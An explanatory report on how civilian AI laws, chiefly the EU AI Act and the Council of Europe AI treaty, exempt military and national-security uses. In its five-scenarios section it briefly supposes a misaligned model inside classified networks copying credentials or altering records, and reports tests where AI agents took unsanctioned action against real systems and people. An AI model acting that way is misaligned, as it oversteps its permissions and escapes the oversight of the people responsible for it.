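# Military and national-security exemptions in civilian AI laws

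## What a military or national-security exemption is, and why laws have them

Most laws that govern civilian uses of artificial intelligence (AI) do not apply to military, intelligence or other national-security work. An exemption is a provision that keeps such a law from applying to this work, or a definition that has the same effect without mentioning the military. The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and American state laws on the most powerful models contain exemptions.

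Suppose a company sells the same language model to a French hospital, which uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, and to the French army, which uses it to rank buildings as possible targets. The AI Act covers the hospital and its supplier. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, breaches of most duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a patient can complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of the decision. Some of these provisions do not apply yet, because EU legislators deferred the dates for high-risk systems, which include emergency triage, in a 2026 amendment (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

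The army's tool falls outside the Act, which exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The army must still follow its ministry's policies, its contract with the company and the law of armed conflict. But no AI regulator may inspect the tool, and people living in a building the tool lists cannot demand an explanation under the Act.

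### How legislators write an exemption

Legislators can exempt military activity by purpose, by actor or by definition. Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts by purpose, so it applies to a private contractor as much as to the army.

An exemption by actor depends on who the user is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set rules for federal agencies but largely exempted those that work on national security, including much of the FBI and of the Department of Homeland Security. *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a Just Security article by two participants in a Senate forum, criticizes this exemption.

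A law can create an exemption by narrowing the definition of a term on which its duties depend. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, requires big developers to assess "catastrophic risk". Its definition of that term excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis lists those words among the amendments to the bill.

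American federal rules often use the term "national security system", which depends on both who uses a system and what for. NIST's *national security system* gives the statutory definition. It covers an information system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for command of forces or as part of a weapon, or that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems do not count as mission-critical. A system also qualifies if the government keeps its information classified at all times. This criterion has no exception for administrative software, so a classified payroll system would be a national security system.

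All these techniques assume that one can tell military AI from civilian AI. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both purposes, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap between the two is unusually small in modern AI. The gap is smallest for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. A law on how developers train models can therefore indirectly affect a military product, even one that is exempt from laws on how AI is used.

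The army's targeting tool is decision support, meaning AI that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that systems that advise commanders may shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and so escape rules that cover only weapons able to select and engage targets by themselves.

### What rules remain

An exempt system is seldom free of all rules. Four kinds can remain.

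| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Courts, regulators, legislative committees | Yes, apart from any classified annex |
| Defence policy | The executive that issued it | The same executive, through its chain of command and internal inspectors | In part |
| Contract | The parties | The parties, mostly after the event | Seldom in full |
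| International law | States together, by treaty or by settled practice | Other states, and courts where they have jurisdiction | The treaties, yes; a state's own legal reviews, seldom |

Constitutions and older statutes still bind the state where a civilian AI law exempts it. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act apply to the American government regardless of what a contract says. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, writes that Congress has imposed some reporting requirements and governance structures on military AI, but no substantive rules on which AI applications the armed forces may pursue.

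Defence policy, meaning the directives and memoranda that an executive issues to its own forces and agencies, fills much of that space. The executive can change or waive these without a legislature. The Department of War (2026), the American defence department, used its January AI strategy to create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore set aside a testing rule that rests on policy alone, but not one that Congress has enacted. Outsiders also cannot enforce such a policy in court. For example, President Trump's order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), creates no right enforceable against the government. It also provides for a classified annex.

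A contract binds only those who sign it. Tillipman explains that a supplier who believes the government is using its model in a way the contract forbids must typically keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money. She adds that many recent AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which lie outside the main federal procurement rules, so even the dispute procedure is whatever the parties negotiated. Still, Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer. Outside observers have trouble checking what governments demand of suppliers. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), which drew on public documents and interviews with officials, concluded that how states build their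 commitments on responsible military AI into faster procurement remains "difficult to establish".

International law applies regardless of any domestic AI law. The most relevant part is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the treaty's parties to review new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* stresses that this review determines whether forces may lawfully use a weapon, whereas procurement can influence its design from the start. A single government cannot rewrite these duties on its own, but there is no standing inspectorate to check compliance with them.

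### Why lawmakers exempt the military

Many legislatures that pass AI laws lack authority over defence. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and EU legislators rely on this division of powers in the explanatory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. American states face a similar limit. In testimony to the US House Judiciary Committee, Frazier argued that federal silence on a national issue does not entitle states to act, and recalled that fear of states interfering in national affairs helped to bring about the Constitution. Limited authority is a good reason for the EU or California not to regulate military AI, but it does not explain why the French parliament or the US Congress, which do have the authority, should leave it unregulated.

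The need for secrecy gives every legislature a reason to exempt military AI. Civilian AI laws rely largely on disclosure, through published assessments, incident reports and explanations to the people affected. A hospital can become safer by announcing that its triage model performs badly for a certain group of patients. But if an army announced which military vehicles its targeting model mistakes for trucks, the enemy could use those vehicles to avoid being targeted. Even a confidential report to a civilian regulator creates another copy that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

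Yet a law can protect secrets without exempting anyone, so secrecy is a stronger reason to hold inspections in private than to have none. SB 53, in AGORA's text, lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security, provided that they describe the redaction as far as national security allows and keep the unredacted version for five years. The critics in Just Security proposed a similar approach for agencies, which would follow the same baseline standards as the rest of the government, with narrow and transparent modifications where national security strictly requires them, and would face stronger independent oversight.

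American officials put most weight on speed. The Department of War describes military AI as a race, wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and tells its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument has force. Defence procurement developed around large hardware, and Goussac and Boulanin note that the F-35 fighter went from a concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. An army that bought AI on that timetable would field models long out of date, and a domestic law can slow a country's own forces but not its rivals'. The White House also says that competitors already use such systems with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

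This argument has no obvious limit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Vice President Vance applying it to civilian industry at the Paris AI summit, where he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the sector and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries. Speed also brings no advantage if the product fails in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, for example, a targeting model trained on forest terrain that misidentifies vehicles in the desert, an error that may stay hidden until the fighting starts. Testing takes time, but a commander would want the supplier to do some of it.

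Finally, armed forces already have their own body of law. A civilian AI law tries to prevent injury to the people a system affects, so it is a poor fit for weapons, which are designed to injure some of them. International humanitarian law sets out whom soldiers may attack and how much incidental harm is too much, and a product-safety regulator has no competence on those questions. EU legislators therefore call public international law the "more appropriate" framework for military and defence purposes, in the words of Mishcon de Reya's text. This reason is weaker outside armed conflict, because the law of war offers little guidance on how a company trains a model, how that model behaves inside a ministry's network in peacetime, or how an intelligence agency monitors its own country's citizens.

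The basic objection to exemptions is that where defence policy replaces the civilian law, the executive writes its own rules and can withdraw them. In June 2026, for example, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI in national security with a single sentence in a new White House order, without a vote in Congress. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a decisive shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. EPIC, an American privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new order pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

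Defenders reply that the new order still requires uses of AI to respect the Constitution and privacy law, makes commanders and agency heads answerable for that, and has them review their guidance every year. They argue that annual review suits a fast-changing technology better than a statute that Congress may not revisit for a decade, and that a new president who changes policy is doing what voters elected him to do. Rozenshtein agrees that democratic government must control how the military uses its tools, but argues that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. He is right about durability, because even a strict, sensible and widely obeyed policy may not last when the official who can rescind it wants to do what it forbids.

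### Five scenarios

How much an exemption matters depends on what could go wrong in the area the law leaves uncovered. The following sections therefore test each case against the same five catastrophe scenarios to establish which barriers, if any, exist in statute, defence policy, contracts or international law.

1. Autonomous weapons fail or escalate at scale. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine one on a tense border that takes warning shots for an attack and returns fire; if the other side has similar weapons, and both have deployed thousands, the exchange could spread before commanders understand how it began.

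2. AI misleads or replaces people in a nuclear crisis. An early-warning model reads an unusual exercise as preparation for a launch, and a second system condenses that reading into a confident briefing. A leader with minutes to decide orders a strike on the strength of it, or finds that an automated procedure has already begun one.

3. AI in intelligence work feeds a disastrous decision or enables mass surveillance. A model could merge stale and doubtful reports into a firm finding that a rival is about to attack, and a government could go to war over it. Turned inward, the same capacity could follow a whole population: during the protests of 2020 the Department of Homeland Security was already using social media monitoring tools to assemble dossiers on protesters and journalists, according to Just Security.

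4. A misaligned general-purpose model is at work inside classified systems. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and the Department of War plans to give leading models to three million personnel "at all classification levels". One of these models might copy credentials or alter records to serve such an aim, in a network where few outside experts have clearance to look. Milder forms of such conduct have occurred in testing: Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

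5. A small group uses advanced AI that a government builds or commands to seize or keep power. Would-be autocrats have always needed soldiers, police and officials, many of whom can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do the surveillance, planning and enforcement would need far fewer of them, and could disregard a lost election or a court order. Rozenshtein sees an early form of the danger in AI that expands presidential authority through mass enforcement and a security apparatus that resists oversight.

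## The EU AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national-security systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system at work, has fewer duties. Article 2 defines which providers and deployers the Act covers, and Article 2(3) exempts military, defence and national-security activity.

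### The text of Article 2(3)

The EU AI Act does not apply "to areas outside the scope of Union law", a limit that would hold even if unstated because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act also may not "in any event" affect member states' competences concerning national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with related tasks.

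The next subparagraph, which matters most in practice, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use a system one has built oneself, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). An army that writes its own targeting software therefore needs the exemption just as a buyer does. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the fullest official reading so far.

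Because of the words "where and in so far", the Act can apply to one use of a system and not to another. The exemption covers systems used "with or without modification", so an army can buy an ordinary commercial product and use it unchanged, outside the Act. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that markets a system for a military purpose and also for a civilian or policing one must make it comply. Under the same recital, the military customer may still use that product for defence outside the Act. A provider's duties therefore depend on the purposes it sells the system for, and each user's duties depend on its own use.

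The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the purpose for which an AI system is used. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a private operator is exempt if an intelligence agency hires it to run live face recognition to gather intelligence. A defence ministry that used AI to rank applicants for civilian clerical posts would have to show that the purpose was defence, not just that it is a defence ministry. The Act still covers police work, including the prevention of threats to public security, and the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

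Normally the Act also binds providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it, so that a European company cannot escape the rules by sending its data to a contractor elsewhere. The last subparagraph of Article 2(3) lifts this rule where the output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An American company could analyse satellite images in Virginia and send its findings to the Polish army without coming under the Act. If Polish customs officers also used the findings for their own work, the use would no longer be exclusively military.

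Recital 24 bases the exemption for defence on the treaty rules on defence policy and on international law. The exemption for national security rests on the member states' sole responsibility for it, the operational needs of national-security work, and the "specific national rules" that apply to that work.

Those national rules vary. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) cite as a good example the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models, much as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. They doubt that the argument holds for states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices. The exemption applies regardless of the quality of a state's rules, so a country with a weak intelligence law has the same freedom as the Netherlands.

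### How the wording grew

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to exempt only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital tied this to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy, but the exemption was still vague. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law pointed out that the treaty chapter on that policy never defines military purposes, and asked whether face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as one.

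Later in 2021, the Council, which represents the national governments, added national security to the exemption in a compromise text by its Slovenian presidency. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and seven other organisations opposed the addition. They argued that the Act sets minimum standards of accuracy, robustness and security for products and leaves national security policy to the states. They also thought it impossible to tell in advance which products would serve only national security, because developers build the same tools for drugs investigations and bomb threats. They proposed keeping a military exemption with tighter wording and making any national-security exemption subject to existing EU law.

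In their common position of December 2022, the governments added defence, extended the exemption to any type of entity and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 kept the Commission's original, military-only wording. That September EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warned in *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) of a "huge regulatory gap" if the governments prevailed.

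The final negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that general-purpose models took up much of the first 22 hours. Parliament seems to have won on that issue, as France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The governments did better on security, where Parliament accepted exemptions for national security and defence, although the word "exclusively" went back into the article. The opening sentence of Recital 24 still lacks the word, an omission left over from the Council's draft.

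Documents since made public suggest that interior ministries and police forces pushed hardest. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* uses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the governments' ambassadors to describe how France engineered security amendments. Henning, writing for the German site Netzpolitik, described a negotiating document in which governments sought leeway for emotion recognition, the automated classification of people by race and the biometric analysis of recorded video. An informal group of senior police officers claimed credit for "important changes in the Council position", according to a document quoted in Statewatch's *Automating Authority*. Armies had less reason to lobby because the Commission had exempted them in its first draft.

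### One product, three sales

Suppose a European company sells software that finds vehicles, weapons and people in drone footage and can match faces against a watchlist. The duties of the company and its customers under the AI Act depend on who buys the software and why.

| Sale | Company | Army | Other user |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) To an army only | No duties under the Act | None | No other user |
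| (b) To an army and a police force | Full provider duties for a high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 | None | Police: no live face matching in public, with narrow exceptions, since 2 February 2025; deployer duties from 2 December 2027 |
| (c) To an army, which later lends it to border guards | None for the original sale | None for its own military use | Border guards: must make sure that the system complies before they use it; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

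In case (b), the police sale brings the whole product under the Act. Matching faces at a distance makes it high-risk, so the company has to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before selling the product. The police may match faces live in public only for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent attack, and normally need a court or an independent authority to approve it first. Without the face-matching function, software that only spotted stolen vans would probably not be high-risk in police hands, because that is not one of the police uses the Act lists.

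The list for border control is broader and includes systems that detect people. In case (c), a drone that only picks out figures walking through a forest is therefore high-risk. Recital 24 makes the entity that uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, responsible for its compliance. Whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may also count as its new provider. The border force, or the army that prepares the software for it, would then have to document how developers trained the system. That information may be secret, and the original company may be the only one that has it.

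The dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* lists border management among the postponed areas. The duties for the same software would start on 2 August 2028 if it were part of a product already subject to EU safety law, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

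Until December 2027, therefore, border guards can use the army's software without meeting the high-risk requirements. Some systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave high-risk systems already used by public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Statewatch notes that the Act also exempts the EU's large policing and migration databases until that year. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but a year later no authority had announced that it was enforcing them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

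### Does the exemption cover models?

A system is what a customer uses, such as a general-purpose model with an interface, tools and instructions. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to it. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

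Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems" for military, defence or national security purposes but does not mention models, whereas the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". The Slovenian text of 2021 referred only to systems in all these provisions because the draft did not yet have rules on general-purpose models. Legislators later added models to both research exemptions but not to the military one. On an ordinary reading, selling to an army therefore does not exempt a developer from its duties concerning models.

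The opening words of Article 2(3) limit the whole Act, including its rules on models, wherever it would affect a state's competence over national security. A government could reasonably argue that this limit covers a model trained solely for its intelligence service. It could also argue that exempting the finished system makes little sense if the EU's AI Office, which supervises models, still inspects the system's main component. No court has ruled on whether the limit covers such a model.

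The argument is weakest for a model on general sale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the rules bind providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A company that sells one model to hospitals, banks and armies has placed it on that market, so its duties apply in full despite the military sales. The army benefits from the testing even though its own system is exempt. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls.

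The protection still has gaps. If the developer retrains the model for the army, for example so that it no longer refuses requests about weapons, tests of the civilian version may reveal little about the military one. A developer can report only the incidents it learns of, and a ministry may forbid it to disclose anything that happens in a classified network. A version that an American developer supplies only to American forces is not on the EU market.

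It is less clear whether the Act's duties on AI models apply to a model that a state trains for its own use. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu lifts those duties when an organisation uses its own model for purely internal processes and the use does not affect people's rights. A targeting or surveillance model would hardly meet the second condition. The state could still invoke its competence over national security, and that claim is strongest here because no commercial sale is involved.

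### The Court of Justice and the treaty

The AI Act does not define "national security", but EU case law does. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about laws requiring telecom companies to keep customer data, the Court of Justice tied the term to the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. It covers activities, such as terrorism, that are capable of "seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures. The European Commission's guidelines, citing other judgments, note that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. The Court also distinguishes national security from public security. The nature, seriousness and specific circumstances of a threat to national security must set it apart from the general risk of crime and unrest.

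*SpaceNet* (2022), on German data-retention rules, repeated that the threat must be "genuine and present or foreseeable" and rest on sufficiently concrete circumstances. A state may order companies to store everyone's communications data only when these conditions are met, and only for a limited period.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts this case law. In *La Quadrature*, the Court treated security work as outside EU law only where the state acts alone. Once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, that law applies. Article 2(3) exempts private companies too. Governments had already tried to include almost the same wording in a 2021 draft regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. If the judgments interpret the EU's treaties, as Vogiatzoglou holds, they take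 precedence over the AI Act's exemption.

Defenders of the exemption cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility" of each member state. They can also argue that the Court's rulings concerned a different question. The Court was interpreting privacy legislation that already applied to telecom companies, and it refused to let governments set that legislation aside by invoking national security. It did not hold that EU legislators must extend every new law to intelligence work. Since legislators could choose not to regulate AI at all, they can presumably choose to regulate only part of it.

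The defenders have the stronger argument that the exemption is valid. Even Constantino and van der Linden conclude from *La Quadrature* only that the treaty did not require legislators to exempt national security. The exemption was a political choice, and probably a lawful one. But that does not let each government decide for itself what "national security" in Article 2(3) means. The phrase is a term of EU law, and the Court can hold governments to the narrow meaning it has already given it.

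*SpaceNet* is harder to apply to the exemption in Article 2(3). Its test decides whether a state may justify a serious intrusion once EU law has been found to apply, whereas the exemption depends on a system's purpose and does not mention a threat. An intelligence service that buys face-recognition software for use against future terrorists has a national-security purpose even if it knows of no concrete plot. The Court would have to extend the test to limit the exemption in such a case.

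The case law has a more immediate effect through data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force. Vogiatzoglou explains that data protection law also exempts national security, but that after *La Quadrature* the exemption covers only purely governmental activity. If an agency's AI system processes records that an internet provider or a police force collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. They limit what the agency may do with the records but do not require anyone to test whether the system works.

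### Governments that plead national security

Governments may stretch the term "national security". Prabu and Wisniak (2026) collected cases from four countries in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. France's 2015 intelligence law permits algorithms to search large sets of communications metadata for signs of terrorism. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference, which the parliamentary intelligence committee called an "omnipresent and lasting threat". Counter-terrorism fits the Court's definition of national security well, but a threat described this way fits less well because the Court distinguishes national-security threats from general and permanent risks.

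In 2018, Spain's government cited national security when it refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The Supreme Court rejected that reason in 2025 and ordered the government to give access. Serbia's government also cited national security when it denied an official request for access to a social benefits algorithm. Neither dispute concerned Article 2(3), and the AI Act does not bind Serbia, which is not an EU member. But the cases show that governments can invoke national security even for systems far removed from terrorism, and the Spanish case shows that a national court can reject the argument.

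Prabu and Wisniak describe two other cases, which are warnings about the future. France used AI cameras to look for "abnormal behavior" at the 2024 Olympics, citing public security. Hungary made it a crime to take part in Pride events and used face recognition on protesters. Neither government invoked national security. Rights groups have asked the Commission to bring proceedings against Hungary for breaking the Act's ban on live face recognition. They could not do so if the exemption clearly covered Hungary's conduct.

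Investigate Europe fears that police with national-security concerns could use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. Under the European Commission's interpretation, police could not do this simply by relabelling their work as national security, because keeping public order falls within the Act. This limit is harder to enforce when an intelligence service works with the police or shares its tools with them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law cites Pegasus, spyware that its maker, NSO, nominally sold for national security but that police forces allegedly also used. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* criticizes the guidelines because law enforcement agencies could use the exemption to bypass the bans.

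### Military systems that pass into civilian use

Recital 24 brings a military system under the Act as soon as someone uses it for a civilian purpose. Critics object that this is too late. A policy adviser at EDRi, quoted in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data, how they trained the model or what they assumed. Civilian high-risk systems need representative and well-documented data, but a military system may have been trained on classified footage of a single war, in which most of the people on screen were combatants, and could treat a crowd at a border crossing as combatants too.

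Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, disputes that military AI is developed without rules. He told Besliu that defence systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This is fair, but the standards have a different purpose. A certificate that software recognises tanks reliably in bad weather is little help to a border force that needs to know how often the software mistakes a child for an adult. Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that a police or prison service will carry out the conformity assessment when it takes over a military system. The Act allows penalties for a service that skips the assessment, but a regulator would first have to find out.

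By contrast, Encompass' *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* argues that armies will find the exemption hard to use. Advanced AI usually starts with commercial providers, who must design their products to comply with the Act regardless of what their military customers want. Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to need two versions, one compliant and one not, and doubts that the second will always be profitable. A company can avoid the cost of a second version by selling the compliant one to everyone. If most do, the exemption will matter less for ordinary software than its wording suggests, and more for weapons and surveillance tools that have no civilian market.

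### What governs exempted systems in Europe

Exempt systems are still subject to national law, defence policy, contracts and international humanitarian law. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds every EU member state. It has no general exemption for national security, although the newer Council of Europe convention on AI has one.

Some EU product law also reaches further than the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, exempts products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence, or designed specifically to process classified information (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). An ordinary commercial program that an army uses unmodified does not qualify, so its maker must meet the cybersecurity rules even though the army's use is exempt from the AI Act.

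The EU also restricts which military projects it funds. The European Defence Fund, created by Regulation (EU) 2021/697, supports joint research and development by European arms companies. The regulation bars the Fund from financing products that international law prohibits, and lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and attacking human targets. The Fund may still finance early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

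This is the closest EU law comes to a rule against fully autonomous weapons, but it is narrow. The ban doesn't cover weapons that attack only radars or empty vehicles, or decision support, where a person formally approves each target. Governments can also use their own budgets to finance what the Fund refuses. The Fund's AI projects include FaRADAI, which has €18 million to develop AI that adapts to military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, which has €13.5 million to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu found that no EU institution has authority to track the systems once such projects end. A Commission spokesperson told her that the Fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that".

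*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) proposes covering the military AI that the Act exempts with a separate European agreement that uses the Act's risk categories. This would avoid amending the Act, but member states would have to agree to limits on each other's armed forces, and the EU treaties let them refuse.

### Which scenarios the Act reaches

The Act does not regulate autonomous weapons, even those that could fail or escalate a conflict at scale. It requires developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to test those models, which a weapon may contain, but it does not require anyone to test the weapon itself. The Fund's condition prevents some EU money from going to the most autonomous designs.

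Much the same applies to AI in a nuclear crisis. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and its early-warning and command systems serve an exclusively military purpose. The Act would not stop France from using a model to summarise warnings for the president, or require it to tell anyone about it.

The Act applies to surveillance by police, border forces and EU agencies, although many of the duties start only in December 2027. It does not apply when an intelligence service watches the same people for a real national-security purpose, and data protection law only partly covers such surveillance. Neither law deals with mistaken intelligence reports that lead a government into war.

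The Act offers the most protection against the risk of a misaligned general-purpose model inside classified systems. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties, treats loss of control over a model as a systemic risk that they must assess. A developer that checks a model for hidden aims before release may find them before any army installs it. After installation, the army can connect the model to any system it chooses, and the AI Office has no right to examine the result.

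A leader who uses AI to seize or keep power would have trouble relying on the exemption before the Court of Justice, because the Court defines national security as the protection of constitutional structures. Using live face recognition against protesters would remain illegal in most cases, as would several other tools of control. But the Act would be difficult to enforce, because national authorities apply most of it and a government intent on ignoring an election loss can obstruct or replace them. The Commission can take a member state to the Court, but such cases usually take years.

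## The Council of Europe treaty and national AI laws outside the EU

The EU has also ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to extend AI rules beyond the EU. The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation of 46 states. It requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. These rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures".

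### National security and national defence in Article 3

Under Article 3(2) of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. This exemption applies only if the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty without any such condition.

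An intelligence service and an army might use the same model to search intercepted phone calls. The government may decline to apply the Convention to the intelligence service's searches, and then does not have to provide the risk assessments, notices and remedies that the treaty otherwise requires. These searches are still expected under Article 3(2) to have a legal basis and to be proportionate. If the army runs the searches for national defence, the Convention sets no conditions. Other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, still apply in both cases.

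The condition in Article 3(2) adds little on human rights. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide to the treaty's meaning but not an authoritative interpretation, security work that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Those tests come from older treaties that apply anyway.

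The duty to respect democratic institutions goes further, and is directly relevant if a small group uses AI to seize or keep power. Article 5 requires parties to take measures against the use of AI to undermine the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. A government could refuse to apply Article 5 to its security services, but it could not claim that Article 3(2) permits them to rig an election. The explanatory report weakens this protection by tying respect for democratic institutions to each party's own legislation, in compliance with international law, because a leader who controls the legislature can change that legislation first. If the army seizes power, the government can argue that Article 3(4) applies and that the Convention imposes no condition.

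The drafters had less choice about defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute keeps it outside the organisation's remit. They took the exemption's wording from the Statute. A party may regulate its army's AI as strictly as it likes, but the other parties have no standing under the Convention to ask whether it has done so.

The treaty's national-security and defence exemptions do not require exclusive use, unlike the exemption in the EU AI Act. The explanatory report narrows the national-security exemption, which applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The treaty still covers dual-use systems when they are intended for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake, which a government can easily claim. The report contains no similar guidance on defence. If soldiers patrol a border with face-recognition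 cameras, the government therefore has a reason to classify the work as defence rather than national security, since doing so removes both the treaty's duties and the condition attached to the national-security exemption.

Prabu and Wisniak criticise both Article 3(2) and the EU exemption, arguing that "national security" is so loosely defined that states can use it to escape oversight. The problem is more serious under the Convention because no court is responsible for interpreting it, whereas the EU's Court of Justice has at least defined the term for EU law. Prabu and Wisniak also report that Serbia bought face-recognition software from Griffeye, a Swedish company, and see a credible risk that the Serbian government will cite national security to justify mass surveillance. Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe but has not signed the Convention; if it did, it could invoke Article 3(2).

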